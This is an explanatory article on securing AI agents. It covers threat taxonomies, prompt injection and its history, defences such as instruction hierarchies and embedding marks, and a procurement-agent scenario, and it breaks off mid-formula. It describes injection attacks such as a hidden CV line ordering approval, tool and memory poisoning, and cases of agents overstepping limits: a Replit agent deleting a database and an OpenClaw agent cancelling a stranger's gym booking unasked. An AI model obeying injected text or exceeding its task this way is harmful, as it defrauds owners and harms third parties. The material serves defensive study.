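# Security threat models and mitigations for AI agents: prompt injection, supply chain and human approval

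## AI agents and the basic terms of security

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with some independence from its user. A language model on its own only produces text. With an email tool, a database tool and a password for each, it can also send messages and change records. Companies use agents to write software, sort customer requests and handle purchasing.

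Agent security concerns how someone could turn that access against the agent's owner, and what the owner can do about it. Much of this is ordinary computer security. The newer part arises because the model reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Words in the email can therefore work as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection, and the result may be a payment, a deletion or a leak.

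### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a detailed account of how one agent works inside. The agent is Codex, which the AI company OpenAI built to write and edit software. Its core is a cycle:

1. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool.
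3. If the model has requested a tool, the software runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first asks to run a command that prints the file. It can't see the file until Codex runs the command and adds the contents to the prompt. In its last message, the model reports that it has added the diagram. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

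The programmer Simon Willison defines a tool as a function that this surrounding software makes available to the model. Engineers call the software a harness, or sometimes scaffolding. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, states, "The model never runs anything." The model writes a request and the harness executes it. This helps defenders because ordinary code controls what happens between the request and its execution. That code can refuse the request, ask a person to approve it, or run it somewhere it can do little damage.

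The text that a model reads before each output must fit in its context window, which is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model can handle in one pass, including its own output. Codex keeps the whole of the old prompt at the start of each new one, so a web page that the agent opened early in a task stays in the prompt at least until the conversation nears the limit and Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. Bolin also describes how each message in the prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with the system's instructions ranked at the top and the user's messages lower down. These roles indicate only degrees of weight, and the model still reads all the messages together as text.

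Some tools come with the agent, and others belong to outside parties, which usually connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for linking AI applications to data sources and tools such as databases, search engines and calendars. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). By August 2026, MCP tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

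### From chatbot to agent

In 2026 six national cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies list five parts of such an agent: the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

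Besides the model and tools in the loop, an agent can have external data sources, memory and planning workflows. External data sources are anything the agent can look things up in, such as a document store or the web. Memory holds material that the agent saves and reads back later. Planning workflows break a goal into steps, and some agents create other agents, called sub-agents, to take on particular steps. Tools, data sources and memory all feed text into the context window. Tools also let the agent act outside its own context, so they are the component that can cause harm most directly.

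A plain chatbot is little more than a model. The six agencies distinguish generative AI, which produces text, images or audio for people to use or act on, from agents, which plan and take actions themselves. Suppose a model drafts a letter to a supplier and gets the price wrong. With a chatbot, the mistake reaches the supplier only if a person sends the letter without catching it. An agent with an email tool can send the letter before anyone has looked. The agencies add that agents make long-term plans and work towards objectives that nobody has fully specified, so the person who set the goal may not know in advance which actions will follow.

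*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, defines an agent similarly, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools and lets it choose among actions. It uses the term "SI agents", for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Product names are a poor guide to whether a system is an agent. Most people know ChatGPT and Claude as chatbots, but both can connect to outside tools through MCP, and a user who links one of them to a calendar and a mailbox has something close to an agent. Security depends on which tools a system has and what access each one provides.

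### A procurement agent

In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation hands its purchasing to an agent, which approves procurement requests and corresponds with vendors on its own. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. The organisation evaluates these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. The workflow also includes a smaller tool that the organisation considers low-risk. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions implicitly.

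Everything the agent reads enters the context window alongside its instructions, so a defender needs to know who can write to each source. The six agencies specify only the agent's access. The right-hand column below and some details in the other columns are inferences from how organisations commonly run purchasing.

| Source | What the agent reads there | What the agent can do there | Who can write to it |
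|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Quotations, questions and reminders from vendors; messages from staff | Send messages in the organisation's name | Anyone who has the address |
| Contract repositories | Contracts, amendments and attached terms | Change contracts | Staff directly; vendors indirectly, when staff file a vendor's draft |
| Financial systems | Invoices, vendor records, payment history | Approve payments | Finance staff directly; vendors indirectly, through the invoices they submit |
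| The smaller tool | Whatever the tool returns | Call the tool | Whoever runs or maintains the tool |

Email is the most exposed of these, because a stranger needs no account or password to put text into an inbox. Vendors wrote much of the content in the contracts and financial records, even though these look internal. The agent's greatest power is approving payments, in a system that outsiders cannot enter directly. But the agent reads text from the inbox in the same context window it uses to operate the payment system.

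### The vocabulary of security

The words that security specialists use for a setup like this are older than AI agents, and most carry over without change.

An *asset* is anything of value that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, lists money and passwords as obvious assets and customer trust as a less tangible one. The organisation's assets include its bank balance and its vendors' confidence that it will pay the right people. Protection covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a contract, this means competitors cannot read the prices, nobody can change a clause without authority, and staff can open the file when they need it.

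An *attacker* is a person, group, organisation or government that carries out an attack, such as a fraudster trying to get the organisation's next large payment sent to the wrong account. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a public glossary, has a separate entry for "adversary", which also covers those who intend harm but have not yet acted. An attacker can also be an insider, as in another scenario from the joint guidance, where the attacker already has a login and some knowledge of the systems.

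A *threat model* states what to protect, from whom, and by what routes an attack could come. NIST's glossary describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that looks at both the attack and the defence. Microsoft divides the work into steps: record the system's purpose and assets, draw how data flows through it, look for what an attacker could do, then choose and track countermeasures. A short threat model for the procurement agent might cover protecting outgoing payments from an outsider who has no password and can only send email to the vendor inbox. If the attacker is instead a member of the finance team, a filter on incoming mail is nearly worthless. For this reason, Microsoft tells teams to check their security assumptions, such as that all logged-in users mean well, and to consider what happens if those assumptions are wrong.

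The *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can try to get into a system, affect it or take data out, to paraphrase NIST's entry for the term. These points include the vendor inbox and the agent's outgoing email, through which confidential prices could leave. The six agencies warn that every component added to an agent widens the attack surface. An agent's attack surface includes documents that a conventional program would only store, because the agent reads them and may act on what it reads.

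A *trust boundary* separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, and requests or data that cross it need to be checked. The organisation has one at the point where mail from outside enters its own systems. Adam Shostack, in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, reports that some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust", and that the new edition of Shostack's threat-modelling textbook says only "boundary". Shostack also observes that people use the word for the location of the line, the policy that should apply there and the technical system that enforces the policy. An organisation may know where its boundary lies and have a sensible policy for it, but no system to enforce it. According to Bolin, Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment, but relies on tools from MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

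MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that mix trusted and untrusted data in one structure or message. Programmers can then lose track of which data has been checked. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with other data in a single input. These agents therefore normally work in a way that MITRE lists as a design mistake in conventional software.

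A *security control* is a measure that lowers the chance of an attack or the harm it does. NIST's *security controls* entry covers management and operational measures as well as technical ones, so a control need not be software. For example, a rule that a clerk must call any vendor whose bank details change and code that blocks payments to unknown accounts are both controls.

*Least privilege* is the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. A privilege is a right to reach or use something otherwise off limits, such as the payment system. Under least privilege, a procurement agent that only prepares payments would have no right to release them. One definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. The six agencies give a small example of a violation, in which a calendar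 bot can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The principle is hard to apply to agents because someone has to know what the task requires, and organisations often choose an agent precisely because they cannot list the steps beforehand. It is then convenient to grant broad access, as the organisation in the scenario did.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. If the organisation caps each payment the agent can approve at €5,000, the agent could still approve a wrongful payment of €4,900, and perhaps several. Microsoft advises that security is never all or nothing, and that a measure that slows an attacker down or limits the damage is much better than none. It is harder to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the task. For now, the six agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work.

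### Who writes the guidance

Advice on securing agents comes from national cybersecurity agencies such as the six above, standards bodies such as NIST and its European counterpart ETSI, OWASP (a volunteer group best known for its ranked lists of software risks), and companies that build or sell AI, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of this advice is voluntary. NIST, the NSA and CISA call their October 2026 practices voluntary, and *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) uses the same word for US guidance on securing the sandboxes where developers test their models.

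## How published threat models divide the risks

An organisation that needs a threat model for an agent can start from several published classifications of what can go wrong. The six national agencies classify risks by the weak part of an organisation's set-up, OWASP by the kind of failure, MITRE by the steps that attackers take, and NIST by where the harmful behaviour originates. One event can therefore have four different names, and some events have a name in only one scheme.

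### The joint guidance of May 2026

The six agencies' joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, came out on 1 May 2026. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It covers mainly agents built on language models, and includes risks from the agents' own behaviour as well as outside attacks. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and give a scenario for each.

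*Privilege risks* come from what an agent has permission to do. In the procurement agent scenario, an attacker takes over the smaller tool that the organisation considered low-risk, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

*Design and configuration risks* come from decisions people make before the agent starts. For example, an organisation adds another company's scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support requests, and gives the component broad access from the start. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent relies on old permission decisions instead of checking each request, the attacker can move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

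*Behaviour risks* cover agents that act in ways their owners did not want. In the scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The category also includes cases with no attacker. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as literally stated in a way that defeats its purpose.

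*Structural risks* arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. For example, a small flaw in how agents hand work to each other could make them replan repeatedly until computing resources run short. Some agents might then invent results, others might accept these as true, and one might pick a malicious tool that spreads harmful instructions to the rest.

*Accountability risks* arise when people cannot trace a failure to its cause. For example, several agents might together approve an incorrect payment. Because each handled a small part of the decision and the logs are scattered, nobody can establish which agent or design choice caused the error.

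These categories overlap a good deal, so they are more useful for reviewing a system than for counting incidents. The procurement scenario, for example, is classed as a privilege risk, but it also involves permissions that nobody reviewed after deployment (design), a compromised outside component (structure) and misleading logs (accountability).

The six agencies limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work because security practices, tests and standards are immature. Until these improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also warn against ever granting agents broad or unrestricted access, and suggest that before giving an agent a repetitive process, organisations consider whether they could simplify or drop it.

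This advice fits poorly with the rest of the document. The agencies report that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, and their scenarios involve payments, refunds and firewall logs. Their detailed recommendations on privileges, third-party components and human approval therefore matter most to organisations that have already gone further than the agencies advise.

### OWASP's list for agents

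OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The names and cases in the table come from the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The descriptions are condensed from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), published a month later.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named at launch |
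|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Text in an email, document or other source redirects the agent to an attacker's aim | EchoLeak, a flaw that exposed data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| 2. Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| 3. Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on more authority than the task needs | None |
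| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent trusts an outside tool, model or other component that can alter its behaviour | An exploit of the MCP connection to GitHub, a code-hosting site |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an open-source agent |
| 6. Memory & Context Poisoning | False content in memory or reference material skews later work | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
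| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One fault or false signal spreads through linked agents | None |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's account of it is convincing | None |
| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | An agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a live database |

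Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these risks are not theoretical, but the evidence behind the entries is uneven. Four have no named case, including both entries specifically about several agents working together. The named cases also differ in kind. Sotiropoulos credits the Auto-GPT example to Positive Security, a security company, so it is a researchers' demonstration rather than a crime with a victim.

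Entries can also describe different stages of the same attack. Sotiropoulos illustrates Human-Agent Trust Exploitation with a finance employee who approves a fraudulent payment after an assistant reports that the payment meets company policy. The assistant was wrong because someone had planted false information in its memory, which is an example of another entry, Memory & Context Poisoning.

### What changed in OWASP's list for language-model applications

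OWASP has kept a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models since 2023 and released a new edition on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from the security vendor Invicti, the older list covers the model as a component inside an application and the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools and memory, so a company with an agent needs both.

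The new edition keeps all ten categories but changes the rank of eight, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information stay first and second. Excessive agency, giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rises from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, where an attacker runs up the cost of using a model, rises from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling, the failure to check a model's output before other software uses it, falls from fifth to tenth. OWASP also renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" to cover leaks of tool descriptions and policy texts as well as the developer's standing instructions.

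Earlier editions relied on expert judgement. For this edition, according to Invicti, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The two rankings agreed closely on excessive agency but differed on prompt injection, which the experts put first but which would not have made the top ten based on the incidents alone.

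Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may be right, but the counts can't confirm it, because vulnerability databases mostly hold flaws that somebody found in a product and reported. A company whose agent has paid a fraudster has little reason to file an entry, and may not know how the fraud worked. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working, but that doesn't follow when successful attacks can go unreported.

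Misinformation, meaning false output that people or software act on, shows the opposite pattern. Experts ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, and it ended up seventh. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. OWASP argues that a wrong answer in a chat window may only mislead its reader, whereas an agent can act on it.

### What MITRE ATLAS catalogues about agents

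MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a catalogue of attacks that dates from 2020. It groups attacks by tactic, the attacker's aim at a given stage, and lists techniques for achieving each aim. MITRE added agent techniques late. Its *Updates* (2025) records new ones in September 2025, developed with Zenity, a company that sells agent security. The September version had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. In May 2026 MITRE (2026) reported that its Secure AI project had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies on agents and language models.

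MITRE's entries are more specific than OWASP's. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers an attacker who compromises a harmless tool that the agent already uses, and so gains lasting influence over what the agent does. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers an attacker who leaves the tool alone and puts malicious content where the tool will retrieve it. The procurement agent's smaller tool is exposed to tool poisoning, so the organisation would have to vet it. A vendor's draft in the contract repository could carry poisoned data, so the organisation would also have to treat the documents there as untrusted.

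ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which helps with the problem of mixed cases in OWASP's list. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in an actual incident. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped the attack patterns around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, onto ATLAS to look for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks.

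The six agencies recommend OWASP's material and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that existing frameworks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. That warning was already partly out of date in May, because OWASP had published its agentic list nearly five months earlier. The agencies include that list in their further reading, but cite the 2025 language-model list when they recommend OWASP. ATLAS's tactics describe what an adversary is attempting, so it has no obvious place for harm that an agent causes without an adversary.

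### The US request for information

NIST has made room for that case. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, asked companies and researchers for evidence and advice. It set no requirements, but it divided the risks that come from having a model inside the system into three groups:

- attacks that expose a model to hostile data, either during training (data poisoning) or in use (for example, indirect prompt injection);
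- models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has put there on purpose;
- models that nobody has compromised, but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example through specification gaming.

NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots that don't act autonomously, the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, and flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login systems.

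The division shows where a problem starts but little about how far the damage can spread. In the procurement scenario, a compromised tool leads to fraudulent payments because the agent has excessive access. NIST mentions least privilege as a remedy but does not list excessive access as one of its risk groups.

### The procurement agent under two lists

The table classifies six possible problems with the procurement agent under both the joint guidance and OWASP's agentic list. The agencies classify the tool takeover as a privilege risk. The other placements are inferences from the published definitions.

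| What happens | Joint guidance | OWASP's agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's email leads the agent to change a vendor's bank details | Behaviour | Agent Goal Hijack |
| An attacker takes over the smaller tool and uses the agent's access | Privilege | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; Identity & Privilege Abuse |
| Nobody has reviewed the agent's permissions since deployment | Design and configuration | Identity & Privilege Abuse, once somebody exploits them |
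| A clerk releases a payment because the agent wrongly reports that it passed all checks | No clear category | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| The agent splits a large order to stay under its €5,000 cap, though nobody told it to | Behaviour | Rogue Agents, loosely |
| A wrong payment goes out and nobody can trace the decision | Accountability | No entry of its own |

A reviewer using the joint guidance would notice the organisation's own neglect, including permissions that have caused no trouble yet and logs that would be useless in an investigation. OWASP has more precise names for the routes an attack can take and an entry for the clerk, who is mostly missing from the agencies' categories. Sotiropoulos recommends logging only as a countermeasure, so a team that checked just the ten entries could forget it.

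Ordinary invoice fraud fits both lists poorly. A forged invoice need not contain any hidden instruction. The agent is still trying to pay valid invoices, but it mistakes a forged one for valid. OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning comes closest, and MITRE's definition of tool data poisoning expressly includes false information. An organisation can't determine from either list which row deserves attention first, because that depends on its own circumstances, such as having a vendor inbox that anyone can write to.

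### Harm without an attacker

There is no attacker when the agent splits an order to get around its cap. NIST and the six agencies count such behaviour as a security risk, but ATLAS is not designed to record it. OWASP is somewhere in between. Sotiropoulos's short definition of a rogue agent refers to "compromised or malicious agents", but the example is the Replit agent, which by Sotiropoulos's account deleted the database during a maintenance task it had made up.

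In an Australian case from August 2026, a man asked OpenClaw to book gym classes. Drawing on the news report, Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that the agent soon found a way to book several weeks ahead, well beyond what the system was supposed to permit. The user, who was fourth on the waitlist for another class, then asked whether he could move to the top. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. In a message reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent reported that it had tested this on the person in first place, that the cancellation had gone through, and that the user was now third.

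On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It classed the incident as specification gaming and referred readers to the joint guidance. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Both descriptions are reasonable because the gym and the user had different things to protect. For the gym, an outsider's software had exploited a flaw, and a check on who owns a reservation would have stopped it whatever the motive. For the user, the agent had gone further than the request, although no hostile text had reached it.

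The argument for including such behaviour in a threat model is that most controls that limit damage work regardless of the cause. An agent that can approve payments has the same privileges whether a fraudster has hijacked it or it has misread its instructions, and a payment cap or a restricted account limits the loss in both cases. Incident responders also may not know at first which of the two has happened, since the logs in the agencies' procurement scenario look legitimate even during an attack. The agencies therefore recommend methods that analyse safety and security together across the whole system.

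But prompt injection and specification gaming have different causes and need different tests. To test for prompt injection, an evaluator puts hostile content in the agent's path and keeps changing it, as an attacker would. To test for specification gaming, the evaluator sets an ordinary task, leaves a forbidden shortcut open and watches whether the agent takes it. Doing well on one test is weak evidence of doing well on the other. In the gym case, for example, a filter for malicious instructions would have found nothing to block. Failure rates also have to be interpreted differently, because a mistake in one of every thousand ordinary bookings may be tolerable, but an attacker who learns what triggers the mistake can repeat it at will.

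A threat model can also define "security" so broadly that it covers every error. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a serious flaw that does not exist, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. Calling this nuisance a security incident would add little.

NIST's arrangement addresses most of these objections. NIST treats the behaviour of uncompromised models as a security risk when it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, but separates it from attacks. An organisation can do the same by planning containment and response for both together and testing for each separately.

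The gym case shows a bigger problem with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which the Directorate repeated in its notice. Booking a gym class sounds very low-risk, but the danger came from the agent's access to a system holding other people's reservations. The agencies' warning against broad access is more relevant, but it might not have helped here either. The agent seems to have had only a customer's access, and a flaw in the gym's system that the user had no reason to expect let it remove a stranger.

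## What prompt injection is and why it resists a complete fix

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model reads untrusted text and acts on it as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it somewhere the application will read it later, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. NIST calls the indirect form "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions. The procurement agent is mainly exposed to the indirect form, through its vendor inbox.

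An attack counts as prompt injection only if its text works as an instruction, so ordinary invoice fraud doesn't qualify. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a plausible story makes the unwanted action look like part of the job.

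### Where the idea came from

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples online. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to write something else. The model followed the instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison saw a security problem because developers were already building products by joining their own prompt to whatever a user typed. Within days, people were making a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot post nonsense and threats.

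Those attacks were direct. The following February, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person writing to the model was also the attacker. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model connected to a search engine or mailbox also reads text its user never chose. They found that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when people viewing the page couldn't see it. The victim is then an ordinary user who has only asked for a summary.

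Definitions of prompt injection still differ. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* requires a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection, where the user is the attacker.

### Jailbreaks, poisoned data and harmful requests

Three other problems look similar but differ in who causes them and when.

| Problem | Who causes it | When | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
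| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who can write something the model reads | During use | The model obeys the outsider |
| Jailbreaking | The user | During use | The model breaks its own rules |
| Data poisoning | Someone who can alter the training data | Before deployment | The model learns a harmful behaviour |
| Harmful request | The user | During use | The model does what the user openly asked |

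Jailbreaking overlaps with direct injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's text imitates a more trusted source, such as the developer's instructions. Others use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks in general. Readers of test results need to check which kind of attack was tested, because a model can resist one kind much better than another. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

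Data poisoning stays in the model until someone retrains or replaces it, whereas an injected email has no effect once it is out of the context window and the agent's memory. Greshake and colleagues also note that injection takes less skill than planting a backdoor and requires almost no control over the model. A harmful request from the user involves no deception about who is speaking, so the remedy is a rule about what the model may do for its user.

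### How parameterised queries stop SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older flaw in websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a purchasing website lets staff search for a vendor by name, and a careless developer builds the query by pasting the typed name into a line of SQL. If someone types the right punctuation followed by a command, the database runs the command as part of the query. An attacker can use this to copy or delete the whole database.

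With a parameterised query, the developer writes the query with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM vendors WHERE name = ?`

The program passes the typed name separately, and the database uses it only as a value to compare with the names on file. If somebody types a command, the database searches for a vendor with that name and finds none. This defense doesn't depend on detecting suspicious text, so an attacker can't get around it with cleverer wording.

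In 2022, Willison hoped for "parameterized prompts", which would put instructions in one field and data in another. A reader soon pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted separate fields for instruction and input, and that injection through the input field still worked. The separation existed in the developer interface but didn't hold inside the model. By April 2023, Willison thought parameterized prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

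### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which advises designers on this difficulty. Its example is a recruitment tool that asks a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model treats part of it as an instruction.

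The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can cure SQL injection because parameterised queries enforce a line between data and instructions.
2. A language model enforces no such line. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. Prompt injection may therefore never have an equivalent cure.
4. Designers should therefore reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks, and should not use a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

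Having a known fix for SQL injection was not enough to prevent attacks. David C dates the first descriptions of the flaw to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, when few websites had dealt with it. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, it led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government during the 2010s. The NCSC fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software, this time without a known fix.

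Other attacks that confuse data with instructions had no single fix either. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies too much data, and the excess spills into memory where the computer may run it as code. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) counts roughly three decades of partial defences, from memory that refuses to run code to safer programming languages. SQL injection was an unusually easy case. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL has a grammar, so a program can work out exactly which parts of a query are code. English grammar does not mark which sentences are commands from someone with authority.

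### Whether models tell instructions from data

The second step is too strong if it means that a model has no way to distinguish text by its source. Tags in the prompt mark the role of each message, and developers train models to treat the roles differently.

Ye and colleagues tested what role tags do inside several models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only the tags' effect. The researchers then showed the models text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. In one model, the probes gave that text a score of 88% for "user" and only 9% for "tool". The model used both the tag and the style as evidence of who was speaking, and the style counted for more.

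Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, and text that sounds like a user might also influence the model in other ways. Still, relying on style is risky for a model because an attacker controls the style of an email but usually can't control its tag.

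The second step therefore needs rewording. Models do infer who is speaking, but nothing guarantees that they infer correctly. David C sometimes makes the stronger claim that a model internally draws no distinction between data and instructions. The NCSC's argument depends only on the weaker claim that models "do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

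If models go by the wrong evidence, developers can try to train them out of it. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's rules first, then the developer's, the user's and finally anything a tool returns. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of exercises for this training. Each exercise gives the model an easy rule from a high-ranking source, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model then writes lower-ranking messages to try to make the first model break the rule, and revises them when they fail. Ordinary code checks whether the first model kept the rule, and the training rewards it for doing so.

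For GPT-5 Mini, the average score for following the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores for general conversation fell slightly. The attacker model faced an increasingly strong opponent, and the gains carried over to kinds of attack that were not in the training, so GPT-5 Mini had learned more than a list of known attacks.

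Training clearly makes attacks less likely to work, but people still got the model to break the ranking in about 12% of their attempts. Parameterised queries, by contrast, stop a database from running any command disguised as a name. An attacker who can send many emails doesn't need a high success rate.

### Marking data inside the network

Research that changes the model itself challenges the NCSC more directly. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing it. The word "pay" normally starts with the same embedding whether it comes from the user or a stranger's invoice, so the model has to infer the source from context.

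*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave a token different embeddings depending on whether it appeared in the instructions or the data. Tokens in the instructions keep their usual embeddings, which are lists of numbers. For tokens in the data, the software rotates each pair of numbers by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). It chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't get text marked as instructions by typing a tag. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks.

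Averaged over six models, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on another. A further experiment suggests the marks themselves caused the drop. When the planted commands had the embeddings of instructions, the model carried them out almost twice as often. On some tests, though, an individual model did slightly worse with the marks than without them.

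This undermines the idea that language models are inherently unable to receive data and instructions in different forms. But marking text does not enforce the separation, because later layers still mix marked and unmarked text, and the model has to learn to respect the difference. The experiments also used only single-turn exchanges and small models, with at most 13 billion parameters. An agent reads its own earlier output, tool results and new requests over hundreds of steps, and Zverev and colleagues leave that setting to later work.

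### Attempts to prove that no fix exists

The NCSC wrote only that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper cure. Pant and colleagues claim a proof that perfect prevention is impossible while trusted and untrusted text pass through the same representations. They start with someone who sees only the model's internal numbers and has to say whether these came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

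error = ½ × (1 − TV)

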